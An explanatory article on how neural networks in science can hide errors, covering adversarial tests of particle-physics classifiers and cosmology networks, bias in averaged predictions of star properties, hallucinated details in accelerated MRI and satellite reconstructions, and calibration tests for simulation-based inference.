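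The tests covered three common tasks on simulated LHC collisions. The first was to separate pairs of top quarks from pairs of W bosons, using 12 quantities per event. The second was to tell jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons, using up to 50 particle tracks. The third was to decide whether an event had more than 60 GeV of missing transverse energy, an imbalance that can indicate an unseen particle. For the first two tasks, the uncertainty was 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles.

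For comparison, the team sorted the events with *cuts*, simple rules such as "more than two jets, the strongest above 60 GeV". They set each network to reject as much background as the cuts did and measured its signal efficiency, the share of signal events it kept. They also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network scores a random signal event above a random background event (0.5 for guessing).

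| Task and network | Signal efficiency, network | Area under the curve, network | Signal efficiency, cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs (about 7,000 parameters) | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 0.394 → 0.394 |
| Quark or gluon jets (about 100,000) | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 0.571 → 0.563 |
| Missing energy (about 400,000) | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 0.405 → 0.401 |

A loss of two percentage points in efficiency can matter in a precise measurement. Suppose the LHC produces 100,000 top-quark pairs and, ignoring background, the network keeps 58,000 of them. A physicist who believes the efficiency is 0.600 will infer 96,667 pairs, 3.3% too few. With this many events, chance variation is only about 0.4%, so the result would disagree with theory by eight standard deviations. With 1,000 pairs, the same error would be smaller than the chance variation. A hidden error of fixed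 size is therefore more dangerous in larger datasets, unless the physicist has already allowed for other uncertainties at least as large.

Most of the events that changed class had been close to the network's decision threshold. The smallest network lost the most. Flek and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a few dominant quantities, whereas the larger networks based their decisions on many tracks. This explanation is a guess, because the three networks also had different tasks and data.

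The contrast with cuts is clear only for top quarks. In the jet task, the network lost 0.013 and the cuts lost 0.008, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The comparison also favours the cuts, because the team chose the changes to make the network misclassify events. Changes chosen to push events across the 60 GeV limit would presumably have hurt the cuts more. Even after the changes, the networks kept more signal than the cuts in all three tasks.

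The team also trained a second network to distinguish altered top-quark events from unaltered ones. Its area under the curve was 0.495, no better than guessing. But the samples can't be identical, because the first network scores them differently. Applying the same threshold to the first network's scores for both samples would distinguish them with an area of 0.51. The second network evidently missed a small but real difference, so an area near 0.5 doesn't prove that two samples match.

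Retraining on a mixture of altered and unaltered events removed most of the loss. For top quarks, the retrained network had an efficiency of 0.603 on unaltered events and 0.614 on altered ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the altered events had been designed to fool the original network, so a new search aimed at the retrained network might find other weaknesses.

Flek and colleagues propose using the same procedure to estimate the hidden uncertainty in a real analysis. Physicists would first set limits on the changes based on what they know of the detector, then generate the altered events and confirm that the usual checks don't detect them. The resulting drop in performance, 0.020 in the top-quark example, is the estimate. The team describe it as an envelope for what could happen within the assumed uncertainties, not a bias that must exist in nature.

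### Is a worst case a fair uncertainty?

Changes chosen to fool a network generally do more harm than random changes of the same size, as with the weather and chemistry networks. Measurement errors are not chosen this way, so the harm from targeted changes is a worst case. Physicists normally quote a systematic uncertainty as one standard deviation, a typical size for the error. Adding a worst case to the other uncertainties as if it were typical would exaggerate the total.

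The changes in the top-quark test also depended on each event's true class, since the search pushed signal towards background and background towards signal. Ordinary detector noise doesn't depend on what produced the event, so it can't cause such changes. A flawed simulation could, for instance if it described quark jets well but gluon jets slightly wrongly. The test is therefore more relevant to errors in the simulated physics than to detector noise, although the limits on the changes come from the detector.

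The estimate could also be too low. Nachman and Shimmin point out that a search may miss the most damaging change, so its result is only "a lower bound for the upper bound". Their demon could not add particles to a jet or split a particle into two, although these processes are hard to simulate. A small effect is therefore reassuring only about the kinds of change the search allowed.

The answer depends heavily on those limits. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) kept the dataset's single-variable plots and correlations nearly constant but did not use measurement uncertainty to limit each change. They could change the network's answer for 89% of events in a Higgs boson task. Under the stricter conditions, Flek and colleagues changed only 2–3% of answers. The networks and tasks differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the limits. Bechtle and colleagues also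 judged largely by eye whether the plots and correlations still matched, so a formal test might have caught some of their changes.

They then trained a detector network to recognise altered events and ran it on real collisions recorded by CMS in 2012. It classified real events as normal about as often as simulated ones, roughly 80% of the time at strict settings. This is mild evidence that real collisions don't resemble the worst case, though the detector can recognise only the kind of alteration it was trained on.

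Bechtle and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing the effect of the worst case with the uncertainties physicists already include. If the effect is no larger, physicists don't need to add anything. If it is larger, they should look for an error they have overlooked, and add an extra uncertainty if they can't find one.

### False detections in cosmology

Cosmologists face a similar problem when they infer the properties of the universe from maps of its matter. The traditional method reduces a map to its *power spectrum*, which records how strongly the density varies at each scale. A network can use the whole map, including details that the power spectrum discards, so its estimates can be more precise.

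In *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, Horowitz and Melchior (2022) trained a network on 10,000 simulations of dark matter to estimate from each map the density of matter and how strongly it clumps, with an uncertainty for each estimate. They then added a faint pattern chosen to shift the estimates. The power spectrum changed by less than 0.1%, well below its natural variation, but the network's estimates moved by about two standard deviations. An astronomer could mistake such a shift for new physics, while the traditional method would not have shown it.

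They also tried a more natural error, in which the recorded density x becomes

x + β / (1 + e^(ax + b)).

With the values they used (a = 0.25, b = −15, β = 3), this adds about 3 units where the density is well below 60 and almost nothing where it is well above. A badly calibrated detector might produce a similar error. The shift was nearly as large as with the chosen pattern. But Horowitz and Melchior had tuned a and b by hand to disturb the network, so this error was also chosen, though from a much smaller set of possible errors.

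A shift of two standard deviations would not count as a discovery. But if the same error affected ten independent maps, combining them would shrink the statistical uncertainty by a factor of √10 without reducing the shift, so the combined result would be wrong by more than six standard deviations.

Later work shows that an unintended error can do as much harm. Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, trained a network on maps from Gadget, a program that simulates gravity, and tested it on maps from other such programs. All the programs are widely used and start from the same physics. The network did well on three of the others, but on a fourth, Ramses, its errors exceeded 20% for both quantities, even though the power spectra of all the programs agreed to within a few percent.

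Ramses computes fine detail only where matter is dense, so its empty regions are smoother than Gadget's. The network had apparently learned from small fluctuations in those regions, some of which may come from the program rather than from gravity. Blurring all the maps over about six pixels and retraining removed the bias but widened the uncertainties. A difference of a few percent in the power spectrum is much easier to notice than one of 0.1%, so this failure was less well hidden than the one Horowitz and Melchior constructed, but it shows that a network can be badly wrong without an adversary.

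Astronomers now test networks for such errors before trusting them. When planning its deep-learning analysis, the Dark Energy Survey, which has mapped galaxies over about an eighth of the sky, contaminated simulated observations with one error at a time and measured how far the answer moved (*Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, 2025). When the team varied how the observed galaxies trace matter, every shift was below 0.3 standard deviations, which met their standard. In *Field-level simulation-based inference with galaxy catalogs* (2023), another network, which infers the density of matter from galaxies, coped with missing patches of sky but did worse with large velocity errors or when it received only red galaxies.

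The largest test of known errors so far is a public competition, the *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Its organisers released 25,856 simulated maps of matter, like those astronomers derive from the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by gravity. The maps included several realistic errors of varying strength, such as mistakes in the galaxies' distances. The leading entries' one-sigma ranges contained the true value 65–72% of the time, close to the ideal 68%. The organisers made the training and test maps with the same simulation program, so the result shows only that networks can allow for errors that researchers have anticipated and simulated. A second phase, on detecting unfamiliar data, was still unfinished in November 2026.

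Scientists may also check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, consider cosmologists who replace a slow simulation with an *emulator*, a network trained to imitate it. Suppose one experiment confirms what everyone expected and another finds something astonishing about neutrinos. Repeating either analysis with the full simulation would take enormous computing power, and scientists are far more likely to do so for the astonishing result. A false discovery therefore has a fair chance of being caught, while an error that makes a new effect look like the expected answer will probably go unnoticed.

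### When predictions become data

Even a network with no hidden flaw can produce a false result if scientists treat its predictions as measurements. Astronomers often have reliable ages or compositions for a few thousand stars, train a network on them, and publish its predictions for many more. Others then average those predictions to study groups of stars. Hogg and Villar argue that an error small enough to accept in each prediction can be serious in the average.

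The problem appears in the simplest possible case. Suppose the true values t of some property have mean 0 and variance 1 across all stars, and each reading is x = t + noise, where the noise also has variance 1 and both follow a bell curve. Half of the variation in the readings is then noise, so the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

t̂ = x × 1/(1 + 1) = x/2.

Halving the readings cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.5. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn to do this, which is right for a single star.

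Now take a group of stars whose true values are all 1. Their readings average 1, but their estimates average 0.5. More stars make the wrong answer more precise:

| Stars in the group | Average of the readings | Average of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 ± 0.01 | 0.5 ± 0.005 |

With 10,000 stars, the average of the estimates is wrong by 100 times its apparent uncertainty, because averaging reduces the noise in the estimates but not their bias towards the overall mean.

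This can also make two groups with the same true values appear different. Suppose a second group of stars, also with true values of 1, is closer to Earth, so its readings have a noise variance of only 0.25. If the network takes the noise level into account, it multiplies these readings by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and its estimates for the group average 0.8. An astronomer comparing 0.8 with 0.5 would wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that nearby stars differ from distant ones.

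Ordinary validation doesn't reveal the problem. If a tester collects all the stars with an estimate of 0.5, their true values average 0.5, so the estimates look unbiased. The bias appears only when someone groups the stars by something else, such as their position in the galaxy.

Hogg and Villar demonstrated this with artificial stars whose ages depended on their distance from the centre of a galaxy. They trained a small network on 4,096 stars to predict age from an imitation spectrum, and it passed validation. They then applied it to 100,000 more stars and averaged the predicted ages at each distance. The resulting relationship between age and distance was wrong by about 30 standard errors near the ends of the range. All the stars came from the same process, so there was no distribution shift.

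The bias is smaller when the data are more informative. In the simple example, noise with a variance of 0.01 would lower the group average by only about 1%. An astronomer could also undo the halving in that example, because the factor is known. For a real network, the bias varies from one input to another, and Hogg and Villar doubt that there are usually enough labelled examples to measure it accurately.

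When the labelled stars are representative, Hogg and Villar advise using only those. In their example, the 4,096 original ages gave a less precise relationship than the 100,000 predictions, but a correct one. If the larger sample is necessary, they recommend networks that estimate the likelihood, which is how probable the observed spectrum would be for each possible age. Likelihoods leave out the assumption about which ages are common, so combining many of them doesn't count that assumption again for every star.

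## Which details in a reconstructed image can be trusted?

An astronomer who estimates a star's age from its spectrum works backwards from a measurement to its cause. A medical scanner does the same for a whole image. It records indirect signals from the body, and a computer works out what image could have produced them. Tasks of this kind are *inverse problems*, and scientists usually write them as

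y = f(x) + e,

where x is the true image, f is the forward model (what the scanner would record without noise), e is the noise and y is the measurement.

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each measurement gives the strength of one wave pattern running across the image. The scanner collects these measurements line by line, and an accelerated scan skips many of the lines to save time. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) lists greater patient comfort, shorter waiting lists and fewer errors from movement among the benefits.

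An accelerated scan doesn't contain enough information to determine every pixel. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to reconstruct knee images of 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements. Adding any of roughly 85,000 independent patterns to such an image would leave the measurements unchanged. These patterns span the *null space*, or kernel, of the forward model.

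Any reconstruction method must therefore choose among images that fit the data equally well. Classical methods use a fixed rule. Total-variation minimisation, for example, picks the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas with clean edges. A network chooses according to what it learned from complete scans. Its images often look better, but they can contain false details or omit real ones. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples from earlier studies. One reconstruction added a fold to a brain, and another removed the evidence of a torn meniscus in a knee.

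### A scanner with two pixels

Even a two-pixel image can be impossible to reconstruct with certainty. Suppose the scanner measures only the sum of the pixels, y, without noise, and every realistic image has one bright pixel (1) and one dark pixel (0). The two realistic images, (1,0) and (0,1), both give y = 1, so the measurement doesn't determine which pixel is bright.

The *feasible set* of a measurement contains all the realistic images that could have produced it. Here it contains both images, which lie √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 apart. A method has to answer without knowing which is true:

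| Answer | Error if the truth is (1,0) | Error if the truth is (0,1) | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0,1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0.5,0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The blurred answer, (0.5,0.5), halves the worst error. No answer can do better, because anything closer than 0.71 to one image is further than 0.71 from the other. But the blurred answer is not a realistic image. A network trained to minimise squared error would still output it if the two images were equally common, for the same reason that deterministic weather networks forecast an average.

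A doctor who sees a grey blur at least knows that something is uncertain. A method that always returns a sharp image has to pick one of the possible images, and a wrong one looks as good as the right one. Comparing the image with the measurement doesn't help either. If the measurement is the sum of two pixels and equals 1, both (1,0) and (0,1) match it exactly.

### The dispute over stability

Much of the early debate was about a related question, whether a tiny change in the measurements can ruin the image. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles. They tested the networks with adversarial perturbations. They also drew playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" on the images to see whether the networks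 would preserve them, and varied the number of measurements. The main results were:

| Network | Tiny chosen changes | Added symbols or text | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI (heart) | Severe false structures | Preserved | Better image |
| AUTOMAP (brain) | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
| MRI-VN (knee) | Severe false structures | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | Clear false structures | – | Worse image |
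| DAGAN (brain) | – | Blurred | Worse image |
| Ell 50 (CT, trained on ellipses) | – | Lost completely | Worse image |

Networks that did very well on one of the first two tests tended to do very badly on the other. For Deep MRI, the smallest perturbation, which was invisible to the eye, was arguably the most dangerous because the wrong image it produced still looked like anatomy. Larger perturbations produced grotesque images that a doctor would have rejected. The same perturbations hardly affected classical methods.

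Genzel and colleagues thought this comparison unfair, because Antun's team had designed the perturbations to harm the networks and not the classical methods. They searched separately for the worst perturbation of each method, including the classical method of total-variation minimisation, and limited all the perturbations to the same size. They trained more than 25 networks on tasks ranging from artificial signals to real knee scans. In every task, some networks were at least as robust as the classical method. The classical method also suffered far more from noise designed to harm it than from random noise.

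They partly blame how developers prepare training data. Developers often take a complete scan, delete most of its lines and train the network to restore the original. The remaining lines match the original image exactly, so the network never trains on noisy measurements and can learn a rule that is accurate but unstable. In one test on handwritten digits, a network trained this way failed abruptly when the chosen noise reached about 15% of the signal. Adding random noise to the training measurements prevented this. Noise-free training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP's training data included added noise.

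*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason for the instability. Suppose the two-pixel scanner also records a faint second signal, equal to 0.01 times the difference between the pixels. This signal is 0.01 for (1,0) and −0.01 for (0,1), so a method can now tell the images apart, but only by turning a change of 0.02 in the measurement into a change of 1.41 in the image. This magnifies some small errors about 70 times or more. If the noise in the second signal can reach 0.01, a reading of zero could come from either image, and no method can reliably separate them.

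Ordinary training rewards accuracy on every example, so it rewards a network for separating such pairs. Gottschling and colleagues showed that networks can sometimes beat classical methods this way, but that they become less stable as they gain accuracy. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) similarly finds that accuracy and stability conflict when the noise is very small, but that networks can be robust when it is large. Both sides may therefore be right about the networks they tested.

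Random noise can also make a network add false details, even when no adversary has chosen it. Gottschling and colleagues added random noise to an image and ran Deep MRI on it. They picked the worst of 100 attempts, then the worst of 20 new ones, then made a single new attempt. In all three cases, the network added a dark area that was not in the image. They tested only one network on one image and judged the results by eye, but a failure that appears in a single attempt is unlikely to be extremely rare.

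A stable method can still be wrong. For example, a method that always returns (1,0) is unaffected by noise, but it fails completely whenever the truth is (0,1). When Genzel and colleagues applied strong, deliberately chosen noise to the knee scans, total-variation minimisation blurred the fine detail. The networks' images stayed sharp, but tiny vessels appeared in the fat around the joint.

The error measure also matters, because an error averaged over the whole image can be small even when a detail is missing. If a reconstruction of 320 × 320 pixels omits a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels that differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range, but is otherwise exact, the root-mean-square error is only 0.5 × √(100/102,400) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6% of the range. Genzel and colleagues mainly compared errors over whole images, so their results are good evidence about overall robustness but weaker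 evidence about small details.

### What counts as a false detail

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, set out to determine which details a method can get wrong without anyone noticing. They start with a definition. Let x be the true image and d a detail that x doesn't have. A method falsely transfers d, at size η, if the following hold for some range of noise:

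- The image with the detail, x + d, is realistic.
- The reconstruction is always within η of x + d.
- The reconstruction is always at least η away from x.
- For at least one value of the noise, the reconstruction is exactly x + d.

If a method returns several images, distances are measured to the furthest one. In the two-pixel case, suppose the true image is (0,1) and the method returns (1,0). The false detail is d = (1,−1), and the definition holds for every η up to 1.41. Because d can have negative values, the definition covers missing tumours as well as invented ones.

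The theory applies mainly to methods that return realistic images and are *consistent*, meaning that the forward model applied to the reconstruction matches the measurement to within the noise. Such a method can transfer only details that are almost invisible to the scanner. If the noise is smaller than ε, the true image and the reconstruction must each match the measurement to within ε, so

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ 2ε.

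A detail that changes the measurements by more than this is safe. A consistent method can neither invent it nor remove it.

A method can also show false details because it is accurate. Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, have the same anatomy except that Anna has a small cyst, and noise can make their measurements identical. A method that correctly shows Anna's cyst for every such measurement will also show a cyst in Ben, because it receives the same input. Iagaru and colleagues prove that, for details at least twice as large as η, a consistent method makes this mistake if and only if it is that accurate on the image with the detail. A researcher can therefore test for the problem without Ben's true image, by simulating noisy measurements of Anna's image and checking whether the method always shows the cyst.

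### Limits that apply to every method

The *worst-case kernel size* is the greatest distance between any two realistic images that could give the same measurement. In the two-pixel case it is 1.41. A consistent method that returns realistic images can't add or remove a detail larger than this, because the true image and the reconstruction are both realistic and could both give the same measurement. The limit depends on the scanner, the noise and the range of realistic images, but not on the network.

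There is also a lower limit. Take a measurement whose feasible set contains two images a distance D apart. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method returning realistic images must get some detail wrong, for at least one possible truth, if either of these is true:

- It is very stable, so that its output stays within η of a single image whatever the noise, where η is less than D/2.
- It is consistent and confident, so that all the images it returns for this measurement lie within η of one another.

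The reason is the same as with two pixels. If all the answers lie close together, they can't be close to both of the images that might be true.

The unavoidable details that Iagaru and colleagues call small are small only relative to the feasible set. If that set includes one scan with a cyst and one without, the cyst may be one of these details. The only ways around this are to return a blur, which isn't realistic, to return a set of very different images, or to shrink the feasible set, for instance by taking more measurements.

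Training with added noise, which Genzel and colleagues recommended, makes networks more stable, but a very stable network meets the first condition, so the problem remains. Iagaru and colleagues accept that the added noise could reduce false details in some cases, but only by making the network less accurate.

The theorem proves that a bad case exists, not that it is common. If only one patient in a million has the image (0,1), a method that always returns (1,0) is almost always right, but it is wrong for that patient, who may be the one with the disease.

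### Searching for other possible truths

To use these limits, a tester needs to know how far apart the images in a feasible set are. Iagaru and colleagues estimate this from a collection of realistic images, without needing the ground truth for the measurement they are testing.

Their first algorithm applies the forward model to every image in the collection and marks those that match the measurement to within the noise. It also computes the distances between images that match the same measurement. The second algorithm finds the largest of these distances.

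Suppose a scanner reads 10.0, with noise of less than 0.5, and the collection has four images that would give 9.8, 10.3, 10.4 and 12.0 without noise. Any of the first three could have produced the reading. If the two most different of those three images differ by 4 units, every reconstruction method will be wrong by at least 2 units for one of them. An expert can look at those two images and judge whether the difference matters.

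The estimate is never too high, but it can be too low because a larger collection might contain a more extreme match. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the collection grows, if the sampling reaches every kind of realistic image. If no image matches, the tester learns nothing from the search.

A second method tests one particular detail in one reconstruction. A radiologist might ask whether the network could have missed a cyst at a certain spot. The procedure has four steps:

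1. Check that the reconstruction is consistent with the measurement.
2. Copy a cyst from another scan and place it at that spot.
3. Remove the part of the change that the scanner would have detected, leaving only the part in the null space.
4. Blend the remainder into the reconstruction and look at the result.

If the new image is realistic and clearly shows a cyst, the patient could have one, and the radiologist can't use the reconstruction to rule it out. If the cyst has turned into an unrealistic smear, a real one would have left a trace in the measurements, so the radiologist can trust the reconstruction when it shows no cyst. The method works only when the forward model is known and linear. Blending also leaves a small trace in the measurements, which should be no larger than the noise.

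### Digits, brains and buildings

Iagaru and colleagues first tried their theory on images of handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12. They trained three networks to restore the originals, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of training. They then inspected 100 reconstructions from each network.

Without noise, the reconstructions were almost perfect, even for digits that the network had never trained on. With noise, some digits were reconstructed as convincing images of other digits, such as a 4 that became a 9, and this happened more often at the higher noise level. The theory predicts this pattern. No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so the kernel size without noise is zero. The closest small images were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 was enough to make some of them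 impossible to tell apart. The kernel size without noise is zero because of the particular digits in this collection, since in general the 144 pixel values of a small image can't determine the 784 of the original.

For MRI, the team simulated scans accelerated eightfold, using more than 16,500 brain images from the public fastMRI dataset. The automatic search failed to find two different brains whose measurements matched to within noise. Even for the two most similar measurements, a standard network could still reconstruct the details that distinguished one brain from the other, so the measurements differed by more than noise. The dataset is large by the standards of medical imaging, but it was too small to contain a matching pair.

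The researchers therefore altered scans by hand. They added blood vessels to one, removed them from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third and added a cyst to a fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic, and the network's reconstructions showed none of the changes. If the fourth scan had been the true one, the network would have missed the cyst. A fifth change, the addition of a larger mass, did affect the measurements, and the part of the mass that the scanner couldn't detect looked quite different from the original mass. A consistent network could not have invented that mass from the unaltered scan.

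Repeating a reconstruction with new noise may not reveal such an error. In one example where the network missed a pasted change, the team gave it ten more versions of the measurement, each with different noise. The reconstructions differed from one another only about 1% as much as they differed from the assumed truth.

The team also swapped the ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs whose measurements were similar enough. The network's worst error was usually higher than the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The network usually produced a ventricle that matched neither image.

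The third test used Sentinel-2 satellite images, which a network sharpened from a resolution of 10 metres to 2.5 metres. When the researchers changed buildings from good condition to bad, almost all of the change fell in the null space, so no method could tell from the original image which condition was right. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the null-space part of the change only blurred them. An analyst could trust that the houses were there because they had left a clear trace in the original image.

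The dataset had only 179 image pairs, too few for a search on whole images, so the team cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each with 64 measured values and 1,024 values to reconstruct. They found several possible true versions of many patches. The network's worst error was often close to half the distance between the two most different versions, which suggests that it tended to produce something in between, like the blurred answer in the two-pixel case.

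### What the tests assume

Most importantly, the tester's set of realistic images must include the true image. If the set for the two-pixel scanner held only (1,0), the search would find one match and give no warning, even for a patient whose true image is (0,1). Images of rare diseases are the most likely to be missing, and those diseases are often what the doctor is looking for.

The set can also be too broad. The satellite search treated each patch separately, so it could suggest a patch of farmland in the middle of a forest. That is physically possible but unlikely, and a network whose input includes the surrounding trees can reasonably rule it out. In such cases the search overstates the practical uncertainty.

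The tester also needs a correct forward model and a limit on the noise. Iagaru and colleagues say that a suitable limit for accelerated MRI is unknown. They simulated a scanner with one receiver coil. Clinical scanners usually have several, each of which records the body from a different position, so fewer details should be invisible to them than to the simulated scanner.

Judging a reconstructed image requires deciding what is realistic and how to measure differences between images. The team compared images only within a chosen region, so that errors elsewhere would not hide a small detail. They point out that no general method can guarantee that a network's output is realistic, and that experts in each field must decide which false details are large enough to matter.

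### New artefacts in hospital scans

False details also occur outside experiments. Iagaru and colleagues note that they appeared in the 2020 fastMRI competition, even in some of the highest-ranked entries. Hospitals also use commercial networks to convert raw scanner data into images. Siemens Healthineers sells one called *Deep Resolve Boost*, whose product page advertises a full knee examination in two minutes "without compromising image resolution".

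A neuroradiology team, Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, compared accelerated brain scans made with this network with standard scans in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (2026). As quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the results for the accelerated scans were:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% of cases |
| Quality the same as or better than the standard scan | 95.7% of sequences |
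| Existing artefacts more pronounced | 27.3% of sequences |
| New artefacts | 84.8% of sequences |

If the second and last figures refer to the same sequences, at least 80% of them had new artefacts and still looked as good as the standard scan or better. The artefacts were common in the brainstem and deep grey matter. In two patients, the temporal lobes had new marks that a doctor could have mistaken for disease. Other scans of the same patients, including detailed three-dimensional ones, showed no lesions there.

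The figure of 84.8% covers artefacts, which are flaws of any kind in the image and often easy to recognise, so it is not a rate of hallucination. The study also compared two separate scans of each patient, so some of the differences may come from the missing measurements or from movement rather than the network. *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI* explains that acceleration itself introduces noise and artefacts, which the network is meant to remove.

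Other clinical studies are more favourable. In *Deep learning-based acceleration and denoising of 0.55T MRI*, a study of scans of a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, two readers saw fewer artefacts in the images enhanced by a network. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* (2026) avoided the problem of separate scans by reconstructing the same raw breast data with and without Deep Resolve Boost and a companion program. The networks reduced noise and made structures easier to see. But readers in such studies mostly rate how clear an image looks, and a realistic false detail wouldn't lower that rating. The doctors found the temporal-lobe marks because they had other scans to compare.

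### When all the generated images agree

Some newer networks generate many images from one measurement. The most common are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into an image. Researchers often treat the variation among these images as a measure of uncertainty. A doctor should be cautious about a spot that appears in half of the images, while one that appears in all of them seems safe to trust.

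This works only if the generated images cover the feasible set in the right proportions. For the two-pixel scanner, a good model would return (1,0) and (0,1) about equally often if they were equally common. A model trained almost entirely on (1,0) might return it every time. The variation would then be zero, so the model would appear certain even when it was wrong. This is the confident case in Iagaru and colleagues' theorem, where a false detail is unavoidable.

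Generating a few more images may not help. If the model returns (0,1) only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear among 11 images, the number that Iagaru and colleagues generated in one of their satellite tests. Variation among the images can still be a useful warning. In one satellite example, the images differed so much that the team used only 7 of the 11, chosen to be close enough to the false image for their theorem about accuracy to apply. Some models, however, generate unrealistic images, which makes the variation meaningless.

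Researchers can also check each generated image against the measurement. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) does this for simulated CT scans, using the statistics of the X-ray detector to define a set of images compatible with the data. It rejects generated images outside this set, even when they look realistic. If the true image in the two-pixel scanner is (0,1), such a check would reject (1,0.5), because its pixels add up to 1.5 instead of 1, but it would accept (1,0), which is also wrong.

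## How is an inferred quantity tested when its true value is unknown?

A network that generates many possible images from one scan gives a range of answers. Scientists also use networks to estimate ranges for single quantities, such as the density of matter in the universe. Unlike weather forecasters, cosmologists never learn the true value, so they test the network on simulated data. A network can pass the usual tests of this kind and still give a range that is too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place for the real observation.

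### Learning from simulated pairs

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the method with a thrown ball. Someone throws it with a fixed force at an unknown angle θ, and it lands at a distance x that also depends on the wind and on measurement error. A distance of 13 metres could come from a low throw or a high one, but not from an angle in between. The *posterior*, which is the probability distribution over the unknown angle given the distance and the model, therefore has two peaks. By Bayes' theorem,

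p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ).

The *prior*, p(θ), describes how plausible each angle was before the measurement. The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability of the distance for a given angle.

Scientists can't calculate the likelihood for a complicated simulator, because thousands of hidden random events may contribute to each result. But *simulation-based inference* only requires them to run the simulator. Deistler and colleagues drew 1,000 angles from the prior, simulated a throw for each, and trained a network on the 1,000 pairs of angle and distance. The network takes a distance x and outputs a distribution q(θ | x) over the angle θ. Training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x), which is low when the network gives high probability to the angle used in each throw.

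Each simulated throw has only one angle, but many throws land near 13 metres. The network does best on average if the probability it gives each angle matches how often that angle occurs among those throws. This distribution of angles is the posterior. After training, the network can give a posterior for a real throw almost immediately.

### What coverage means

*Coverage* is how often a stated range contains the true value. In the earlier example, the stars' true values average 0, the true values and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and the best estimate from a reading x is x/2. The correct posterior is a bell curve centred on that estimate with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the 90% range is x/2 ± 1.16. Over many stars, 90% of these ranges contain the true value. If a network got the centre right but made every range half as wide, its coverage would be 59%.

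The figure of 90% is an average over all the stars. For stars with one particular true value, even the correct posterior has a different coverage:

| True value | Coverage of the correct 90% range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |

Halving the readings helps for typical stars and hurts for unusual ones.

### Ranking the true value

The most common test is *simulation-based calibration*. Cook and colleagues proposed the idea in 2006, and Talts and colleagues gave it its present form in 2018. It has five steps:

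1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to produce data.
3. Give the data to the network and draw, say, nine samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true value. This is the rank, from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat many times and check that all ten ranks are about equally common.

If the posteriors are correct, each true value and its nine samples come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 9. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the range of the samples too often, which makes ranks 0 and 9 too common. If they are too wide, the middle ranks are too common. If the estimates are too high, the low ranks are too common.

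*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses 200 simulated cases with 1,000 posterior samples each. With 200 cases, chance alone can move a measured coverage of 90% by about four percentage points either way, so a test of this size can't detect small errors.

With unlimited simulations, a correct posterior always passes simulation-based calibration, but passing doesn't prove that a posterior is correct. Modrák, Moon and colleagues prove in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) that the posterior for a quantity is correct only if the ranks are uniform within every possible subset of the data, not just overall.

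### Random reference points

Ranking works on one number at a time, so it can miss errors in how several parameters vary together. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), which tests many parameters at once.

The tester again draws true parameters, simulates data and samples the network's posterior, but also picks a random reference point in parameter space. The tester then finds the fraction f of posterior samples that are closer to the reference point than the true parameters are. If 300 of 1,000 samples are closer, f is 0.3. If the posterior is correct, f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

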